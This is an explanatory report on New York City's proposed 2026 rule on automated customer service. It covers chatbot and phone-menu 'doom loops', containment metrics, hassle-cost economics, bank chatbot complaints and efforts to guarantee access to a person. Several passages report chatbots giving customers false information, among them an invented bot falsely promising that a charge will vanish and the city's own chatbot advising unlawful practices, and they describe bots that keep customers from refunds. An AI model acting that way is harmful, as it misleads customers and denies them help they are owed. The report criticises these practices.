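# New York City's proposed rule on automated customer service

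## The proposal of October 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

On 20 October 2026 the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the agency that regulates how businesses in the city treat their customers, proposed a rule on automated customer service. The rule would cover the chatbots and phone menus that companies put between customers and staff. A business that uses one would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine, give answers relevant to their problem, and offer some way to reach a person. DCWP is targeting the "doom loop", in which customers keep being sent back to menus or answers that do not address their problem.

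The proposal is not yet binding. DCWP scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the rule's starting date would depend on the volume of comments, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026), published by the local news site Gothamist. The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale.

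On the day of the announcement, Levine told reporters that companies "have hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and to delay refunds, and that he worried AI would make matters worse. His complaint is about what companies already do, often with technology much older than chatbots, which helps explain why the proposal also covers phone menus. DCWP also cited research by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and by Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to the group's *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

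Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration calls the rule the first of its kind in the country, and Levine told reporters that he wants other cities and states to copy it. Several states have passed laws on chatbots, but Sundaram found that these mostly deal with disclosure and safety, particularly for children, and that few if any single out customer service. New York would not be alone, however, in requiring businesses to help customers reach a person. A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require businesses to try to put a customer through to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

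### One customer and one charge

Denise, an invented customer, has been charged $120 by her internet provider for a modem she sent back in August. She has the postal receipt. She calls the provider on her lunch break, and a recording tells her to press 2 for billing. The billing menu lets her hear her balance, pay it, or set up automatic payments, but not dispute a charge. She chooses the balance, hears a total that includes the $120, and is returned to the main menu. She goes through the menus again. Then the recording refers her to the company's website and the call ends.

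A chat window opens on the website under the name "Max". Denise types that she was charged for a modem she already returned. Max replies with instructions for returning a modem. She explains again and gets a link for printing a shipping label. On her third try, Max replies that the charge will drop off her next bill automatically. That is false, since the provider removes such charges only when an employee matches the return to the account. She asks for a person, and the window shows her a list of topics to choose from. Her lunch break is over, so she closes the window.

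DCWP's proposal would make it a deceptive trade practice to use a chatbot or phone menu without telling consumers clearly at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative, according to *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie. This requirement is relevant from the first line of Denise's chat this afternoon, because she did not know whether Max was an employee.

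The proposal also addresses the repeated passes through the billing menu and the useless replies about returning a modem. It would bar a business from promising customer service and then "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that do not deal with their problem, or giving them unresponsive, irrelevant or erroneous information. That wording comes from *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary of 2 November in Chatbots Behaving Badly by Markus Brinsa, who writes about chatbot failures. Because the conduct must be repeated and unreasonable, one badly designed menu, encountered once, would probably not put the provider in breach, but Denise's whole lunch break might. Another part of the proposal, on how customers can leave the automated system, deals with the list of topics she got when she asked for a person.

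The proposal concerns whether Denise can get a real answer, not who is right about the modem. A human representative, meaning a person who handles the request on the business's behalf, might look at the receipt and still refuse the refund.

Denise's provider may count her conversation as a success, because companies often judge a chatbot by containment, the share of automated conversations that end without reaching an employee. Her conversation ended that way, as did that of another customer who asked for a shop's opening hours and got them. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that a company that looks only at containment cannot tell whether a customer's problem was solved or the customer gave up.

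### The machines

The phone menu that Denise reached used interactive voice response, a system that answers calls with recorded or synthetic speech and routes them by keypress or spoken word. Someone at the company wrote the menu in advance as a tree of choices. If none of the choices covers the caller's problem, the menu can help only by offering a key that connects the caller to a person.

A scripted chatbot works much like a phone tree, except that the customer types instead of pressing keys. The software looks for words that its designers expected, such as "modem" and "return", and displays the reply they wrote for those words. It can display only sentences that an employee wrote, so it does not make things up, but its reply may not fit a case that differs from the one the employee had in mind. For example, it can answer "I already returned the modem" with instructions for returning a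 modem.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Chatbots built on one write a new reply each time. They handle unexpected phrasing far better and can keep track of a complaint's details over many turns. But a fluent reply may be wrong, and the customer often cannot tell. Max's promise that the charge would disappear by itself was such an error.

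New York's own government ran into the same problem. Under the previous mayor, Eric Adams, the city offered an AI chatbot to answer business owners' questions. When the news organisations The Markup and The City tested it in 2024, it suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, both contrary to city law, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*. In January 2026, Mamdani singled out the chatbot at a press conference on the city's budget gap and planned to end it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A rule that dealt only with circular menus would miss part of the problem, because the chatbot answered promptly and on topic even when it was wrong.

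An AI agent goes a step further than a language-model chatbot: it can act as well as converse. The company connects it to its billing or booking systems and gives it permission to do certain things, for example to issue refunds up to $50. An agent with the right permissions could have looked up the modem's return and taken the $120 off Denise's bill in a minute. Without them, it is in the same position as a chatbot, however well it writes. (The word "agent" causes some confusion here, because call centres also use it for their human staff. A caller who says "agent" to a phone menu is asking for a person.)

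DCWP's proposal applies regardless of these distinctions. Sundaram reports that it covers any automated customer service system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. That includes both a 1990s phone menu and a new AI agent, but presumably not an employee who types her own replies with some help from software. Because the test is broad, the city doesn't have to argue over what counts as AI, and a company can't escape the rule by going back to an older, worse system.

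### The agency, and why it is writing a rule

DCWP licenses some types of business and enforces various workplace laws and the city's Consumer Protection Law, which bans deceptive and unconscionable trade practices in the sale, lease, rental or loan of consumer goods and services. Levine can issue subpoenas. If a company will not settle, the agency can sue it in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. Levine previously ran the consumer protection bureau of the Federal Trade Commission, the national agency that does similar work.

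The City Council, the city's elected legislature, passes local laws. An agency such as DCWP can write rules only under powers that a law has already given it. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and then adopts a final text, which may differ from the draft. DCWP's rules are in Title 6 of the Rules of the City of New York, and chapter 5 of that title is assigned to the Consumer Protection Law, according to DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026). Commentators sometimes call a proposed rule a law, as Davy (2026) does in the title *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, although the text correctly refers to proposed rules.

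Many agency rules fill in the details of a particular local law. DCWP's *Requirements for High-Volume For-Hire Vehicle Services and Protections for Drivers* (2026), for instance, sets out how app-based car services must send the notices that a 2026 local law requires. The customer service proposal rests directly on the Consumer Protection Law's general ban, not on a recent local law, and names a practice that the ban is to cover. Sometimes the agency does both in one proposal. DCWP's *Self-Storage Facilities and Storage Warehouses* (2026) proposes both licensing details under two local laws of 2025 and prohibitions on deceptive and unconscionable practices in the storage business.

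On 5 October, two weeks before DCWP's announcement, the Council held a hearing on a package of AI bills. In testimony for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected that the bills' broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could capture ordinary customer service technology. The bills are separate from DCWP's rule, and DCWP could adopt the rule even if the Council rejected them all. However, a local law would prevail over a rule that conflicted with it.

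Under present law, WilmerHale explains, DCWP cannot pursue a business for an unconscionable practice until it has completed a rulemaking, which takes a long time. Without a rule, the agency cannot take Denise's provider to court on the ground that the doom loop is unconscionable, however badly the provider behaves. A bill introduced in the Council on 12 November, with support from Mamdani and Levine, would let the agency move faster.

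An earlier DCWP rule gives some idea of how long a proposal takes to come into force. City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani, Commissioner Levine Announce First-In-The-Nation Municipal “Click to Cancel” Rule* (2026) records that in April 2026 the agency published a draft "click to cancel" rule, which requires businesses to make subscriptions easy to end, and opened a 30-day comment period. The rule took effect almost six months later, on 1 October, and New Yorkers can now file complaints under it (City of New York, *Click to Cancel*). Until it took effect, a New Yorker who could not cancel a gym membership had no claim under it. In mid-November, a customer in a doom loop likewise had no claim under the proposed rule on automated customer service.

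### The legal terms

A *deceptive* trade practice is a statement or other conduct that tends to mislead consumers. A shop that tags a coat "was $400, now $200" when it never sold the coat for $400 is deceiving people, even if $200 is a fair price. In the proposal, the chat window named Max is a simple example, and the doom loop is a less obvious one. The reasoning seems to be that a company that advertises customer service but supplies only circular menus has misled people about what they would get.

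An *unconscionable* practice unfairly exploits a consumer's weaker position, such as a lack of knowledge or ability, or leaves a gross disparity between the price paid and the value received. It need not involve a false statement. For example, a salesman might persuade a man who reads little English to sign for a $3,000 water filter that sells for $200 down the street, and every word of the contract could be accurate. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, the proposal would make the doom loop both deceptive and unconscionable. The second label fits because the company controls the only way to reach it, and the customer can't get through.

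A *rebuttable presumption* is an assumption that stands unless the other side overturns it with evidence. When a car runs into the back of another that has stopped at a light, for example, New York courts presume that the driver behind was at fault. That driver can escape blame by showing, say, that a third car pushed him forward. Under DCWP's proposal, a business that runs an automated system and offers none of the specified routes to human help would be presumed in breach unless it proved otherwise.

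### How firm is the promise of a person?

News coverage has tended to omit this last device. In *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*, a report for the news site Semafor, Gold (2026) writes that the rule would require businesses to connect people "quickly" to a human agent if a chatbot cannot meet their requests. Sundaram describes a requirement to let customers talk with a person instead of the machine. A reader of either report could easily conclude that New York is about to create a right to speak to a person immediately.

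The text is more qualified than that, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly, which finds no absolute duty to supply a human being on request. Businesses would be expected to offer a single-step transfer, meaning that one action, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", puts the customer in line for a human representative. If nobody is available or the wait is unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives instead. Brinsa's commentary is one person's reading, but it is a better guide on this point than the news reports, which leave out details such as the number of alternatives.

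If Denise calls her provider at eleven at night, the rule as the headlines describe it would require a person to answer. Under the text as Brinsa describes it, the provider could instead let her leave a message and tell her when to expect a call back.

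## Why customers get stuck, from phone menus to AI agents

Denise's internet provider employs somebody who could match the returned modem to her account, but it put a phone menu and a chatbot between them. Companies have built such barriers for decades, partly because machines answer simple questions cheaply and partly because a customer who gives up costs even less. Levine's complaint about delayed refunds concerns the second reason. Good evidence shows that customers get stuck and that companies can profit when they do, but it is much harder to establish how often companies intend this.

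### From the bank counter to the chat window

The history is easiest to follow in banking, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, set it out in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance*. Customers first took their problems to employees at a branch. Banks then opened call centres so that customers could get help without travelling. As the banks grew, they moved many of the call centres' functions to interactive voice response, which routed callers to the right staff and reduced costs. Routing can save a caller with a mortgage question from having to explain it to the credit card department first, but the same menu can also end the call.

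Online chat came next. Employees answered the messages at first, but largely to save on labor costs, companies later replaced them with chatbots in the same window, some with human names. Customers who had learned to expect a person in the chat now had to work out whether they were talking to one, as Denise did with Max.

Capital One launched a text-message chatbot called Eno in March 2017, and Bank of America announced its chatbot, Erica, in 2018. By October 2022, nearly 32 million customers had used Erica, in more than a billion interactions. About 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and by the time of the CFPB's report, the ten largest American commercial banks all had one. Much of the industry still relied on simple scripted systems.

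Such systems handled disputes poorly, for two reasons. First, a scripted chatbot may begin the dispute process only when the customer uses words that its designers listed, so "dispute a charge" might work where "this isn't mine" does not. The CFPB compared the experience to typing commands into an old computer, and thought it was worse for people with limited English. Second, the chatbot could often check only the bank's own records, so if a record was wrong, the chatbot repeated the error to the customer disputing it. Denise's account lists an unreturned modem, so a chatbot that reads the account will tell her that she has not returned it.

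Language models have largely solved the vocabulary problem. Banks were only beginning to try them when the CFPB wrote. Wells Fargo had announced a chatbot that used a language model to interpret customers' messages, and Morgan Stanley was testing one that gave scripts to its human financial advisers. The CFPB warned that such models could not reliably distinguish correct information from incorrect. It relied on tests of early systems such as the first ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which today's models far surpass. But even a better model can't correct a faulty account record unless the company gives it the means to check the facts and permission to make the change.

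### What containment counts

An employee can talk to only one caller at a time, and the company pays for the whole shift, including the minutes between calls. If an employee costs $30 an hour, counting wages, equipment and supervision, and handles six calls an hour, each call costs $5. Software can hold thousands of conversations at once, and each additional one costs very little. With these hypothetical costs, a company that receives a million requests a year would save about $50,000 for every 1% of requests that its software keeps from reaching an employee.

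Actual savings per conversation may be smaller. The CFPB cited reports that chatbots save about $0.70 per interaction and $8 billion a year. Those figures imply more than 11 billion interactions a year. Erica took about four years to pass one billion, so the figures probably cover much more than American banks. The average probably also includes many conversations that replaced no phone call, such as those with customers who would otherwise have looked up their balance themselves.

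Containment, the share of conversations that end without reaching an employee, appeals to managers because it closely tracks this saving and is easy to measure. The software records whether it transferred a conversation, but to learn whether it solved the problem, the company has to ask the customer or check whether she gets in touch again.

Suppose two chatbots each hold 1,000 conversations in a week and pass 300 of them to employees. The first correctly answers the other 700 customers. The second correctly answers only 350, and the other 350 get frustrated and close the window. Both have a containment rate of 70%, and both save their companies the same number of calls. If the second company then adds an obvious button for reaching an employee, and all 350 frustrated customers press it, containment falls to 35%. At $5 a call, staff costs rise by $1,750 for the week. A manager who looks only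 at those two numbers will conclude that the button was a mistake, and may remove it.

No one set out to wear customers down. Chatbots Behaving Badly argues that this can happen without intent if a company takes fewer conversations with staff as proof that its automation works. The commentary adds that customers end up doing unpaid troubleshooting for a service they already pay for. Their time does not appear in the company's accounts. DCWP's draft would have businesses count the customers who return within 72 hours, but that would miss those who gave up for good.

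In *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots*, an article for the business magazine Entrepreneur, Small (2026) likewise blames the companies that deploy chatbots more than the software. He argues that if a company puts saving money ahead of helping customers, its chatbot will too. On this view, a more capable model might make things worse, since it could keep a conversation going longer and more pleasantly without solving anything. This is a conjecture, based on the fact that a chatbot can score well on containment without being good at resolving complaints.

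### How hassle costs reduce refunds

Companies can save on refunds as well as staff time. Dukes and Zhu (2019) showed in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, published in Marketing Science, that a company can reduce what it pays in refunds by arranging its service in tiers. The employee who first answers can offer little or nothing. A manager can offer more, but to reach the manager the customer has to explain the problem again, wait and perhaps argue. This extra time and effort is called a hassle cost.

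A customer who has heard the first employee's offer must decide whether to go on. In a simplified version of the model, she continues only if

*p* × *R* − *s* > *h*

where *R* is the refund she wants, *p* is the chance that the manager will grant it, *s* is the smaller sum she can have now, and *h* is her hassle cost, expressed in dollars. The company knows that customers reason in this way and arranges its tiers accordingly. Customers with small claims stop early because the extra money is not worth the trouble. So do many people with false claims, because they expect the manager to refuse them.

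Suppose 500 customers ask a company for money in one month. A hundred of them have serious claims for $120 each, as Denise does, and 300 have small claims for $40. The last hundred ask for $120 that the company does not owe them, and a careful check of the records catches three out of four of these claims. The company could let the first employee check each claim and refund it in full if it passes. Or it could allow that employee to offer only a $15 credit, without checking, and send anyone who wants more to a manager. Reaching the manager takes enough time and patience that every customer would pay $40 to avoid it.

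| Who asks | Owed to each | Company pays with one tier | Company pays with two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 customers with serious claims | $120 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 300 customers with small claims | $40 | $12,000 | $4,500 |
| 100 customers with false claims | $0 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| All 500 | | $27,000 | $18,000 |

With two tiers, customers with serious claims go on to the manager, because an extra $105 is worth $40 of hassle. Those with small claims would gain only $25 by going on, so they take the $15 credit. A person with a false claim has a one-in-four chance of $120, worth $30 on average, which is also less than the $40 of hassle, so they take the credit too.

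The second tier saves the company $9,000 a month. Only $1,500 of that comes from people who were owed nothing, and the other $7,500 is money the company owed to honest customers. The hundred who pressed on to the manager also bore $4,000 worth of hassle, which benefited nobody. Honest customers therefore lose $11,500 in total, which is more than the company saves.

Suppose a chatbot now replaces the first employee, with the same $15 limit, and the company makes a manager so hard to reach that customers put the hassle at $110. Even the serious claims are no longer worth pursuing, since they would bring only an extra $105. All 500 customers take the credit, and the company pays out $7,500 instead of $18,000 without refusing anyone. Raising the hassle slightly, from just under $105 to just over, is enough to stop a whole group of valid claims at once.

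Real customers differ in how much spare time they have. Denise has only a lunch break to recover $120, while a retired neighbour with the same bill might have all afternoon. The neighbour gets the refund and Denise doesn't, although their claims are equally good. Hassle therefore sorts people by spare time as well as by the merit of their claims, so it is a poor way to detect fraud even if it does deter some.

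Dukes and Zhu used a mathematical model to work out what a company could gain, but did not measure what companies do. According to Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, Zhu acknowledged that they had drawn on anecdotes and published reports instead of examining customer service across industries. The newspaper still reported that companies deliberately use inefficient processes in the hope that customers will give up. The University of Minnesota, where Zhu teaches, also announced that the frustration is "by design". The model supports a narrower claim, that tiers can be more profitable, so a company that cares only about profit may have a reason to keep them. Dukes and Zhu's *Why Is Customer Service So Bad?* (2019), written for Harvard Business Review, attributed deliberate inefficiency to "a subset of companies".

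That article also reported that Americans spent an average of 13 hours a year waiting in phone queues, at an estimated cost of $38 billion, and that a third of customers with complaints had to call at least twice. These figures predate chatbots built on language models and reflect ordinary understaffing as well as any deliberate obstruction.

Companies have a legitimate interest in filtering claims. RetailWire's *Is a hassle cost justified in resolving customer service issues* lists fewer illegitimate claims among the study's findings, and a shop that refunded everyone who asked would soon raise its prices. The invented example also leaves out that angry customers may take their business elsewhere, so competition might punish companies that overdo it. But this may not work well because, according to the CFPB, customers who are signing up cannot see how hard it is to reach a person, and find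 out only once something has gone wrong, so a bank that spends money on good service gets little credit for it from new customers.

The study concerns human employees and managers, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. The CFPB made a similar inference when it suggested that some companies might choose automation to raise revenue or reduce losses, because a machine may be less likely than an employee to waive a fee or negotiate a price.

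### Complaints about bank chatbots

For its 2023 report, the CFPB reviewed the market and read complaints people had sent it about financial companies. It was already using the phrase "doom loops" three years before DCWP's proposal.

One person received a debt collection notice from a company where they had no account. The phone menu asked for an account number, and the chatbot kept telling them to log in, which they could not do without an account. A credit card customer tried to make a payment on the day it was due, but the virtual assistant sent them in circles until they expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. A third customer was trying to refinance a mortgage. The lender could not see their credit report, although an automated system said it was available, and for two weeks neither the customer nor the lender could reach a person to resolve the problem.

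These cases explain how people get stuck better than surveys do. The designers of the first system assumed that everyone who contacted the company was a customer. The third system had no way to handle an error in its own record. In both cases, the designers hadn't anticipated the person's situation, and the system offered no way out of the loop. Besides wasting a customer's time, a loop can lead to late fees or delay a loan.

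The report is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The CFPB gave no count of the complaints about chatbots and no estimate of the share of conversations that go wrong. People whose questions a chatbot answered had no reason to write in, and the complaints the CFPB quoted are the customers' own accounts. One of them may not concern a chatbot. The customer describes three "agents" in a chat service who promised to open a dispute and failed to, but doesn't say that the agents were machines. They could have been badly supervised employees with no authority.

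The CFPB also cited a survey in which 80% of consumers who had used a chatbot came away more frustrated and 78% needed a human agent after the chatbot failed to help them. Those numbers are surprisingly high, given that banks then used chatbots mainly for simple tasks such as checking a balance. The survey may have captured people who had harder problems or who remembered their worst experience.

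Later complaint figures are hard to interpret. In *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, Berry (2026) reported for the trade newspaper American Banker that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice the 3.2 million of the year before. The agency blamed abuse of its complaint system by social media influencers and by credit repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records. The increase is therefore not evidence that service got worse. By September 2026 the CFPB had also made it harder to see customers' own descriptions of their problems. In *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake*, Tal (2026) argued that this deprived financial companies of a valuable source of information about their business. The restriction also makes the 2023 study harder for outsiders to repeat, just as banks move to newer systems.

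### Surveys, from 2023 to 2026

According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, DCWP cited a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner as part of the evidence for its proposal. The survey found that customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes.

The gap between the two tasks makes sense. A return usually follows fixed steps. The customer gives an order number, and the software checks the date and issues a label. In a billing dispute, the customer says the company's records are wrong, and somebody has to weigh her evidence and decide whether to refund her. Denise's conversation began as a billing dispute, but Max handled it like a return.

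The Gartner figures do not show how much of the failure was the chatbot's fault. Billing disputes are hard for human staff too, so the 17% is difficult to interpret without a matching figure for human representatives. Some of those customers may also have been wrong about the bill and counted a correct refusal as a failure. The survey is also old. In 2023 most companies still used scripted chatbots, and few of these could make changes to a customer's account. The survey is good evidence of the problem customers had then, but much weaker evidence about an AI agent installed in late 2026.

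Newer surveys find that customers are still frustrated with service that goes beyond scripted chatbots, although they measure frustration differently. According to Small, a report by Qualtrics, which sells survey software, found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. That was four times the rate for uses of AI in general, which implies a general rate of about one in twenty. By the public's own account, then, AI was doing badly at customer service compared with its other uses. Yet more than four in five of these users saw some benefit, a far better result than the survey that the CFPB cited in 2023 would suggest. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results do not show a trend. Customers who reported a benefit, such as a quick answer, may also not have received the refund they wanted.

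ConsumerAffairs' *Customer service AI bots not ready for prime time, survey suggests* describes another survey, of more than 600 American consumers, by the software vendor Glance. It found that companies replied faster through automation, but customers became more frustrated. Glance recommended combining AI with human support and paying more attention to whether customers' problems get resolved. Vendors' surveys often favour the kind of product they sell, so this one deserves some caution. Its finding does fit the arithmetic of containment, however, because a chatbot can reply quickly without giving a useful answer.

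Trust is also low. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance Landscape Analysis* (2026) describes a nationally representative 2025 survey of more than 4,000 Americans, the largest and best-designed sample among these newer surveys. Three quarters had at least some worry that financial companies' use of AI might be biased or treat people unfairly, and only 8% thought existing laws protected them adequately. The questions covered all uses of AI in finance, including decisions about loans and fraud, so the answers are only limited evidence about chatbots in particular. In August 2026, Crosman reported in *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?* that experts thought banks still had work to do before customers would believe their chatbots.

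After the CFPB published its report, the American Bankers Association, the banking industry's main lobby group, cited a poll from the previous October in which 95% of Americans with a bank account rated their bank's customer service as good or better, according to FOX Business' *Banking industry pushes back on CFPB's warning over use of AI chatbots*. The poll and the complaints can both be accurate. Most customers in any given year have no dispute with their bank, and they rate it on routine matters that machines handle well. If 3% of a bank's customers fell into a doom loop, the bank could still score 95%. DCWP aims its proposal at this minority, which an average over all customers tends to hide.

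### AI agents and the Bilt case

By early 2026 some companies had AI agents handling their basic customer service, and one early case went badly.

Bilt offers credit cards that let people pay their rent and earn points for it. Early in 2026 it relaunched its cards with a new bank partner as Bilt 2.0. Some rent and mortgage payments then arrived late or failed, and cardholders began to incur late fees. They sought help from the AI agents that handle Bilt's basic customer service. According to a statement of 11 March by Protect Borrowers (2026), customers described agents that could not do what they asked, supply basic information or solve their problems. Some cardholders learned that live support was unavailable "due to high volume" and ended up with the chatbots again. Protect Borrowers later did research with Columbia Law School that the city cited for its proposal.

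Christina, a law student in Boston, told the group that Bilt had charged her for rent immediately but paid her landlord almost a week late. When she texted Bilt, a bot replied that the company was too busy and told her to send an email. She did, and received an automated reply that did not address her concerns. Bilt could count both the text and email exchanges as finished while her problem remained unresolved.

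Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group that wanted the CFPB to investigate Bilt, relied on testimonials and on social media posts, many of which the financial journalist Jason Mikula had collected. This material cannot show how many cardholders had trouble or how many the AI agents helped. A sudden wave of failed payments would have overwhelmed a human call centre too. But a human employee who could not release a payment would at least have known who to pass the complaint to, whereas these customers reported that they could not find anyone. The case suggests that a company using the newest technology can still reproduce the failures of a 1990s phone menu if its AI agents lack permission to fix problems and no employee can take over.

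### The case for automation

Machines do some of this work better than people. A chatbot answers immediately, at any hour, and a customer who wants a shop's opening hours or a new password doesn't need an employee. When these customers leave the phone queue, the wait also gets shorter for someone like Denise. How much customers gain depends heavily on what the company does with the time it saves. If automation takes 700 of every 1,000 requests, a call centre that keeps all its staff can spend more than three times as long on each of the remaining 300. A centre that lays off 70% of its staff has the same time per request as before, and the remaining requests are harder.

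Financial companies that report the most value from AI tend to keep their staff involved, according to EMARKETER's *Banks find AI's sweet spot*. The article draws on data from 400 institutions, which Glia published in 2026. The best systems handled large numbers of routine requests while employees dealt with the complicated ones, and these systems understood more than 92% of what customers asked. Glia sells AI to banks, and its figure covers only the best systems. The figure also measures only understanding, and a system that understands a demand for a refund may have no authority to pay one.

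The best-known experiment in this field concerns AI that helps employees. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers decided whether to use them. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less experienced among them improved the most. Because the study measured resolved issues, it is stronger evidence of benefit than any containment rate. But a worker was always there to catch bad suggestions, so the result does not show that customers would do as well if the company removed the worker.

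Companies that went further with automation have not all taken the same approach. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that adopted a customer service chatbot early, was reinvesting in human staff by April 2025 even as its use of the chatbot grew, according to a report cited in The Deep's *AI Was Supposed To Fix Customer Service*. The company seems to have decided that it needed both human staff and the chatbot.

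Citizens Financial, an American bank, is investing in AI agents. It is spending $300 million to rework nearly 50 processes, including its call centre, and expects returns of $450 million by 2028, according to *Sticker shock* by Evident, which tracks the use of AI in banking. The bank is still piloting the call centre agents. Evident thinks consumers are willing to give chatbots a second chance. Whether the bank's customers benefit will depend on details such as how large a refund an agent may approve and how soon it hands a disputed charge to an employee.

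## Attempts to guarantee access to a human, 2023 to 2026

No general American law requires businesses to let customers speak to a person, so a company can leave a customer with an automated agent. In 2024 federal officials began trying to require access to a person in a few industries, but they did not finish. California will require it of large companies from 1 January 2027.

### The warning to banks

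The CFPB's 2023 report on bank chatbots included a legal warning. Banks must obey the same consumer finance laws whether a person or a machine answers the customer, and in a short companion page the CFPB explained how a bad chatbot might lead a bank to break them. A bank that gives a customer inaccurate information may be committing an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice. The CFPB had also found violations where companies failed to resolve customers' problems accessing their money or making payments.

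On that reasoning, the credit card customer who went in circles on the day a payment was due might have had a case. Someone who lost an hour to a chatbot but suffered no other harm probably would not, because none of these duties concerns time. The report did not add such a duty, and in a footnote the CFPB disclaimed any intention "to impose any obligations or define any rights". Banks learned that the bureau was watching them, but the report set no limits on the number of menus or the length of a wait.

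The American Bankers Association cited its satisfaction poll and replied that chatbots were an additional channel and that customers could still choose to speak to a representative. Several of the people who had complained to the CFPB disputed that customers still had this choice.

### One button, four agencies

In August 2024 President Biden's administration launched "Time Is Money", a campaign against corporate practices that waste customers' time. The CFPB would start writing a rule to let customers of financial companies reach a person by pressing a single button, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Effort to Crack Down on Everyday Headaches* (2024). It also planned rules or guidance on when a bank's chatbot is unlawful, such as when customers believe they are talking to a human. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a similar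 button for phone, broadband and cable companies. The health and labor secretaries could only make requests of health insurers, which they did in an open letter to the companies' heads, according to The Star's *Speak to a human. Cancel with a click* (2024).

The plan needed four agencies because each regulates different industries. None of these measures on reaching a person would have covered a gym or a furniture shop. DCWP can address such businesses together because the city's Consumer Protection Law covers consumer goods and services generally.

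Like the single-step transfer in New York's proposal, the single button puts the caller in a queue but does not shorten it. If Denise's provider employs too few people, she can press 0 and still spend her lunch break on hold without reaching anyone.

The campaign also included a more direct remedy for one industry, a Department of Transportation rule that requires airlines to refund cancelled flights automatically. This spares passengers the hassle of asking. It works because the airline already knows which flights it cancelled, whereas Denise's provider does not yet know that it owes her anything.

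The FCC opened its inquiry on 23 October 2024. It asked about timely access to live representatives, the role of AI in customer support and how easily customers can return equipment, according to tlp.law's *FCC Adopts NOI Seeking Input on Customer Service Practices* (2024). Engadget's *The FCC will review the broadband industry's lousy customer support* reported that the commissioners split 3–2 on the vote. The inquiry could only gather information, so the FCC would have needed a full rulemaking to impose a duty.

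Cable television companies already had such a duty. The FCC's inquiry asked whether they were meeting it and whether to extend it to other providers, according to Mondaq's *FCC to Scrutinize Customer Service Practices Across Communications Industry*. Under the FCC's cable standards, which date from the 1990s, a representative must answer at least 90% of calls within 30 seconds, including time on hold, in normal conditions. The local authorities that grant cable franchises can enforce this standard, so American cities have had the power to police waiting times since then, though only in the cable industry.

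### After the change of administration

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the campaign had not produced a binding requirement to provide a human agent. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, the consumer advocate Elliott (2026) found that the CFPB never published a proposal for the single-button rule or opened a comment period. He writes that Washington "almost fixed this", but that overstates the progress made, because the Biden administration announced the rule with five months left in office and left no draft. Consumer Reports had sent the bureau a memo with recommendations on chatbots and phone menus.

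The CFPB has archived the press release for the 2023 report, with a notice that its information may be outdated. Agencies routinely archive old releases, so this is weak evidence of a change in policy. The Federal Trade Commission completed another part of the campaign, a rule on cancelling subscriptions, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025.

The FCC returned to customer service in March 2026, this time to bring call centre jobs back from abroad. The FCC (2026) asked for comment on letting customers transfer a call to a location in the United States, making companies disclose where their call centres are, and requiring staff to be proficient in American English. Before the vote, the law firm HWG LLP (2026) reported that the draft would let a customer ask for a transfer at any point in a call with an offshore centre. The customer could not be made to wait longer than callers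 whom the company had sent to American staff from the start.

That limit is relative, so if callers to the American centre spend 50 minutes on hold, the transferred caller may too. And because the right arises during an offshore call, a customer stuck in a phone menu might not be able to use it. The FCC published the text on 23 April as *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), and it remains a proposed rule.

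In July 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. The bill would require companies to tell callers when they have reached a foreign call centre or an AI system, and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States. Companies that moved call centres abroad would lose access to some federal grants and loans. The bill had evidently not become law by August 2026, when Elliott was still asking why Washington left consumers stuck with chatbots.

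### How California's bill changed

Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, introduced the Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) in January 2026. It would have required large businesses to provide a live representative by phone or online chat within five minutes of a request, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026). Santa Monica Daily Press' *Lawmaker Proposes Guaranteed Access to Human Customer Service* identifies a district of the Communications Workers of America as the bill's sponsor. The union represents call centre staff, who stood to gain jobs from the bill.

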